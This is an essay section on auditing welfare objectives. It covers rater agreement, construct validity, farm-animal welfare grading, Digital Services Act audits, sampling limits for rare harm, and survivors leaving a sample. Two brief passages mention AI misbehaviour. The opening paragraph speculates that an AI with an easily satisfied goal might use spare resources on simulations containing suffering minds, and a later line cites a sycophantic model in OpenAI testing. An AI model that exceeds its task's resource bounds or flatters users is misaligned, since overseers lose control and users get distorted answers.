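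Gloor also gives a reason to be wary of goals that are easy to satisfy. An AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip needs few of its resources for this and can use the rest for research and simulations that might contain suffering minds. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would have less to spare. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether such an AI would run these simulations or whether anything in them would suffer. But if Gloor is right, a ceiling on the goal isn't enough, and a designer would also have to limit the resources that the AI uses to reach it.

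## Auditing a welfare objective

For a limit on suffering to protect anyone, someone must be able to check whether the system has stayed within it. A company's own tests aren't enough. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT for Teens looked excellent, but outside testers called the product an unacceptable risk. An independent auditor can settle such a dispute only if the objective is precise enough to test.

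Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will "reduce distress among our users". Before an auditor can check the promise, she needs seven things:

- a written definition, such as "severe distress means panic, despair or thoughts of self-harm"
- a measure, such as the share of conversations in which two clinicians both find severe distress
- a covered population, such as all conversations with adults in the EU, in every language
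- a baseline, such as the rate among users who still have the old model
- a pass mark, such as at most 5 conversations in 10,000
- access to data, including the right to draw her own random sample
- evidence that independent raters agree about the same conversations

Each gap in the objective gives the company a way to pass the audit. For example, the company can count only English conversations if the objective doesn't specify the population, or compare a good June with a bad January if it doesn't specify the baseline.

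Raters sometimes agree by luck, so their agreement needs a correction. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies agreed about 74 per cent of the time. Their kappa would be 0.48 if each accepted half of the replies, but only 0.19 if each accepted 80 per cent. The auditor therefore needs the individual ratings as well as the percentage agreement. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the ratings are right, because two clinicians who follow the same bad guide will agree on the same wrong answers.

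### Does the measure capture the concept?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from the social sciences to computer systems. Many of these systems are meant to measure something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's needs, so they have to infer it from something observable.

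Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. One respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 in one year and 96 the next. A British benefits system had a similar fault because it counted income over a month that began when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Its developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the calculated income changed.

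A reliable measure can still be wrong, like bathroom scales that always read five kilos too heavy. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. Suppose a care home measures its residents' suffering by counting complaints:

| Aspect | Question | How counting complaints could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | The ward for advanced dementia appears to have no suffering |
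| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | It misses people who suffer quietly |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | Nurses' pain ratings rise while complaints fall |
| Discriminant | Does it track something else by mistake? | Complaints depend mostly on who speaks the staff's language |
| Predictive | Does it predict what should go with the concept? | Residents who complain more don't sleep any worse |
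| Hypothesis | Does it fit what we already know? | Complaints don't fall when residents get effective painkillers |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Staff discourage complaints |

Real systems fail these tests too. Some American hospitals used programs to find the patients with the greatest care needs, but many of these programs predicted future costs instead. Costs depend on access to care as well as need, so Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with the same needs. Only 18 per cent of the patients one program selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. A ministry that measured suffering by spending on treatment would make the same mistake, because it would record the least suffering in places where people couldn't see a doctor.

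The convergent test can mislead an auditor if the trusted measure has the same flaw as the measure being tested, as in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic model. Similarly, two programs that estimate crime from arrests will agree about neighbourhoods where the police make more arrests, even if both are wrong. Jacobs and Wallach also insist that validity is a matter of degree, so an auditor should report the result of each test rather than certify a measure as "valid".

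AI developers have been slow to adopt these tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and produced a checklist for benchmark designers. It warns that a high score may mean little, or even mislead, if the tasks are only weakly linked to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A year later, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still found that construct validity had received limited attention in AI evaluation.

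The problem gets worse when one language model grades another, as in several of OpenAI's distress tests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) separates random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. Grading more conversations reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. If a model misses three in ten distressed users because they write in slang, it will find about 700 of every 1,000 cases however many conversations it grades.

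### From freedom from hunger to a life worth living

Farm-animal welfare has a longer history of audits, and its standards have included both negative and positive objectives. In 1964, Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* described how British factory farms confined their animals. The British government appointed a committee under the zoologist Roger Brambell, which reported in 1965 that an animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs, all of which an inspector can check by looking.

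According to *How Can We Assess Positive Welfare in Ruminants?*, the Farm Animal Welfare Council, a government advisory body, formalised the Five Freedoms in 1979 from the ideas in the Brambell report. The first four are negative objectives about suffering, usually worded as freedom from hunger and thirst; from discomfort; from pain, injury and disease; and from fear and distress. Only the fifth, freedom to express normal behaviour, concerns what an animal can do.

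No farm can meet the first four literally, because animals need some hunger to prompt them to eat, so an auditor needs to know how much hunger is too much. The Five Domains model, which David Mellor and Cameron Reid proposed in 1994, instead sorts the causes of good and bad welfare into nutrition, environment, health and behaviour. Auditors then assess how these affect the animal's mental state. Early versions of the model covered harm, and later ones added pleasure, comfort and interest.

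A farm can remove suffering without providing anything good, for example by keeping healthy, well-fed hens in a clean shed with nothing to do. *Positive Welfare and the Like* points out that withholding opportunities might not make an animal suffer, but it does deny the animal the chance of positive welfare. An inspector who checks only for hunger, injury and fear would pass the shed, while one who looks for play or exploration might fail it.

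In 2009 the Farm Animal Welfare Council proposed that every farm animal should have a "life worth living" from its own point of view, and that a growing number should have a "good life". This standard covers both negative and positive welfare, and sets the minimum at the zero point. It is hard to audit because experts such as Norwood and Shields can disagree about whether the same chickens' welfare is above or below zero.

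Scientists have since tried to define positive welfare more precisely. *What Is so Positive about Positive Animal Welfare?* (Lawrence, Vigors and Sandøe, 2019) described positive animal welfare as a response to too much focus on avoiding negatives, but found it unclear what the idea added to existing research. In *A consensus on the definition of positive animal welfare* (Rault, Bateson and colleagues, 2025), 20 researchers agreed on a definition. Roughly, an animal has positive welfare if it flourishes, with mostly positive mental states and growing competence and resilience.

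That gives an auditor a much better idea of what to look for, but "mostly" could mean most of the animal's time, which would ignore intensity as the U-index does, or a total that includes intensity. The consensus also covers only positive welfare. *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools* says that after nearly 60 years of research, there is still no commonly accepted understanding of animal welfare as a whole.

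According to *How Can We Assess Positive Welfare in Ruminants?*, most farm audits still focus almost exclusively on signs of harm, such as lameness, wounds and fear. Some newer protocols assess both harms and positive states. *The First Protocol for Assessing Welfare of Camels* takes its list of harms from the Five Freedoms and its emphasis on positive states from the Five Domains. It has a definition of welfare and ways to measure it, but researchers still have to find out what scores are acceptable.

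### How drinking troughs can decide a herd's grade

Welfare Quality, a protocol from a large European research project, has a pass mark. *Dairy cows welfare quality in tie-stall housing system* lists 29 measures for dairy cows, grouped under 12 criteria and four principles: good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. The criteria include the absence of "prolonged" hunger and thirst, which avoids the problem of requiring that a cow never be hungry.

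An assessor watches the herd, examines individual cows and interviews the farmer. As *The relationship between common data-based indicators and the welfare of Swiss dairy* explains, she turns her observations into figures for the herd, such as the percentage of lame cows, and then into a score from 0 to 100 for each criterion. Further formulas combine these into a score for each principle, and the protocol limits how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. The four principle scores determine the grade:

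| Grade | All four principles score above | And in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 55 | Two score above 80 |
| Enhanced | 20 | Two score above 55 |
| Acceptable | 10 | Three score above 20 |
| Not classified | Any other result | |

(The protocol also allows a small tolerance around these numbers.)

Suppose a herd scores 60 for housing, 60 for health and 30 for behaviour, but only 12 for feeding because its drinking troughs are few and dirty. Its grade is Acceptable. Better troughs could raise feeding to 60 and the grade to Enhanced. A second herd has good troughs but many lame cows. It scores 60 for feeding and housing and 30 for behaviour and health, so it is already Enhanced. If the farmer cures the lameness and raises health to 70, the grade stays the same.

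Researchers have found much the same on real farms. *Using Expert Elicitation to Abridge the Welfare Quality® Protocol* cites an analysis in which the availability and cleanliness of water predicted 88 per cent of the overall classification of dairy herds, while other analyses found that lameness and death rates had a negligible effect. *Animal-based welfare indicators for dairy cows and their validity and practicality* reports that measures which experts trained to use the protocol considered highly important had less influence on the grade than measures they considered less important.

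Water can account for the 88 per cent without having been given 88 per cent of the weight, because a measure can dominate a grade if it varies a lot between farms and often pushes them across a threshold. If every farm had perfect troughs, water would make no difference to the ranking. Thirst is a serious welfare problem, so it belongs in the protocol. But a count of troughs indicates the risk of thirst, not whether any cow is thirsty, whereas lameness is a welfare problem that can be seen in the cow.

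Farmers can choose changes that improve their grade over changes that would do more for the cows. *Obtaining an animal welfare status in Norwegian dairy herds* reports that just over half of the herds were Enhanced, none was Excellent, and the two without a classification had very low scores for thirst. It cites a Dutch study in which improving water was the most effective way to raise the grade of low-ranking herds, while other improvements did little. A farmer who wanted a better grade and could afford either troughs or a vet would buy the troughs.

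The designer of a grade can catch this before publishing it by varying one measure at a time across the range found on real farms and counting how often the grade changes. If troughs change the grade more often than lameness does, but experts think lameness matters more, the formula needs revising. Publishing the four principle scores beside the grade would also help, because buyers could then see a herd's health score.

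Even with a better formula, the protocol has two weaknesses. First, assessors rely on the farmer for some facts, including the number of deaths and of cows too ill to stand, and the farmer has the most to lose from reporting them. Second, the protocol's main test of positive emotion, in which the assessor judges how relaxed or happy the animals look, is easy to leave out. *Environmental Variables in the Mexican Tropics*, which adapted the protocol for cattle in Mexico, omitted both this test and the measure of access to pasture.

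### Auditing harm without an agreed pass mark

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives a negative welfare objective the force of law, but the objective has no agreed measure or pass mark. The largest online platforms and search engines, those that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month, must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious negative effects on people's physical and mental well-being. Each company must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Quaritsch (2026) explains in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* that the Act lists kinds of risk without giving a general definition, and requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

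The companies fill in much of what is missing. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* reports that the final audit rules removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria for the company's. An auditor who disagrees with the company's benchmark can still say so in a comment. In the audit report Google (2025) published for its Google Play app store, the accounting firm EY wrote that the service has to develop benchmarks and interpret terms, and that different acceptable benchmarks can give "materially different measurements". EY examined some of the store's algorithms but gave no assurance about their design or operation.

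In the first round of DSA audits, which covered 19 services, auditors mostly checked paperwork. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that they asked whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a remedy. The Act also requires an extra assessment before a company launches anything likely to have a critical effect on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this assessment, but didn't say whether any particular launch should have had one. To judge that, they would have needed a threshold for "critical", which nobody had set. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticised auditors' reluctance to interpret the law or assess systemic risks in any depth, especially those from recommender systems.

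Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative conclusions on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found basic gaps in how X had examined its recommender system, moderation and advertising. Four other services received no conclusion on these duties because the European Commission was already investigating them. X rejected FTI's recommendations and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round.

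In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO reached no conclusion on the main systemic-risk duties. BDO's stated reason was that the Commission had opened proceedings and BDO hadn't obtained enough documentation of the reasons or "benchmarks/criteria" behind them. The same report makes X responsible for developing its own benchmarks. So BDO could apply X's benchmarks only where the regulator hadn't objected to them.

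The table shows the second-round conclusions from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services. KPMG itself audits some platforms under the Act.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences those risks | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
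| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |

KPMG attributes the many comments to the systemic-risk duties being open to broad and subjective interpretation, and sees a need for further guidance. The overall opinions are even less informative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty. In the same situation, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

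*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that many auditors again withheld conclusions in the third round. Because of investigations, KPMG didn't assess how TikTok protects minors, and Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the online shop Shein. FTI, however, found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. It also said that the online marketplace AliExpress, which had rated its own risk of fraud as "very low", hadn't shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough.

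Auditors have a fair reason to be cautious, since the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. But they could report what they found in the evidence they did have, as FTI did, and say what might change their view. Otherwise the audit omits the areas where a regulator already suspects harm.

None of this shows whether users are better off. Scott and Jahangir note that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping people safe, and that several companies have changed how they score risks, which makes years harder to compare. The Brussels Times' *EU report warns online platform design is driving harms for children* describes an official finding that recommender systems and other features can foster "addiction-like behaviour". An audit would be more useful if the Commission specified a questionnaire for this behaviour, an age group and a maximum rate. An auditor could then survey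 a random sample of users and compare the measured rate with the maximum.

The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so OpenAI will need an independent audit of risks it has so far measured mostly by its own rules. The Commission is also evaluating the whole Digital Services Act and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

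### No cases in 3,000 conversations

An auditor with a good measure and full access can still easily miss rare suffering. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a month. The auditor draws 3,000 at random, clinicians read them all, and none contains severe distress. The company wants to announce that there were no severe cases.

If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in 3,000 independent conversations is

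(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The probability of an empty sample is 5 per cent when the rate, p, is about 0.1 per cent. A higher rate would produce an empty sample less than 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. In 10 million conversations, that allows up to about 10,000 cases. When a sample is empty, dividing 3 by its size gives the approximate upper limit at this confidence level.

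To show that there were at most 100 cases, the auditor would need to establish a rate of at most one in 100,000, which means reading about 300,000 conversations and finding no cases. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours.

Other problems weaken the limit. If the clinicians miss 30 per cent of the cases they read, it rises from 10,000 to about 14,300. If the 3,000 conversations come from only 300 people, and someone in severe distress shows it in all of her conversations, the auditor has effectively sampled 300 people, and the limit is 1 per cent of users.

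The auditor could look where distress is more likely. Suppose a program flags 100,000 of the 10 million conversations, and clinicians read 1,500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged ones. They find distress in 150 of the flagged conversations, which suggests about 10,000 cases among all those flagged. They find none in the unflagged conversations, but a sample of 1,500 is too small to rule out nearly 20,000 cases among the 9.9 million unflagged. Searching the flagged conversations is a good way to find people who need help, but it doesn't show how many the program missed.

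The same sample would be ample for a positive objective such as average satisfaction. If 3,000 randomly chosen users rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10, and their answers have a standard deviation of 2, the average is accurate to within about 0.07 points at 95 per cent confidence. A company could know its users' average satisfaction precisely and still have almost no idea how many of them are in agony. Auditing a negative objective about the worst suffering therefore takes a much larger sample, or gives a much weaker guarantee.

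### When the sufferers leave

An average can also improve because the people who were suffering are no longer in it. Suppose 1,000 users rate their distress from 0 to 10 in January, and the company asks whoever is still using the chatbot again in June:

| Survey | Answers | Average distress |
|---|---|---|
| January | 900 people at 1 and 100 at 9 | 1.80 |
| June, after 50 of the most distressed have left | 900 at 1 and 50 at 9 | 1.42 |
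| June, if the 900 are also slightly worse off | 900 at 1.3 and 50 at 9 | 1.71 |

In the second row, average distress has fallen by a fifth although nobody feels better. In the third row, it has fallen although 900 people feel worse. Using the total instead of the average doesn't help, since the total falls too.

The auditor should follow the same 1,000 people, including those who left. If she can't reach the missing 50, she can calculate the lowest and highest averages their scores could produce. In the second row, the average for all 1,000 would be 1.35 if all 50 were at 0, and 1.85 if all 50 were at 10. January's figure of 1.80 lies between the two, so she can't conclude that distress has fallen.

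Farms have the same problem, because a farmer can lower the percentage of lame cows in the herd by sending them to slaughter. The audits under the Digital Services Act may have it too. KPMG reports that negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the first two rounds, but its percentages exclude the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. FTI's negative conclusions on X's systemic risks dropped out of the figures when BDO declined to judge those risks. This would have happened whether or not X had changed anything. KPMG's figures don't show how much of the overall fall has this cause.

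### A checklist for finding the fault

When an objective fails one of these tests, the fault often lies in how someone specified it, and fixing the measurement alone won't help.

| Failed test | Fault to look for in the specification |
|---|---|
| Trained raters disagree about the same case | The definition leaves borderline cases open |
| The score changes when nothing else has | The measure depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the start date |
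| The score improves but a separate measure of the same thing doesn't | The measure leaves out part of the concept, or people are gaming it |
| A minor measure decides the grade | The weights or thresholds don't match the stated priorities |
| The average improves but the people followed individually don't | The covered population excludes those who leave, die or don't answer |
| Nobody can say what would have happened otherwise | The objective has no baseline |
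| An empty sample still allows more cases than the limit | The pass mark concerns rare harm, but nobody has set a sample size to match |
| The auditor can judge only by the company's own benchmark | Nobody independent has set the pass mark |
| A place with no suffering and nothing good in it passes | The objective covers only harm, and its authors should say whether they meant that |
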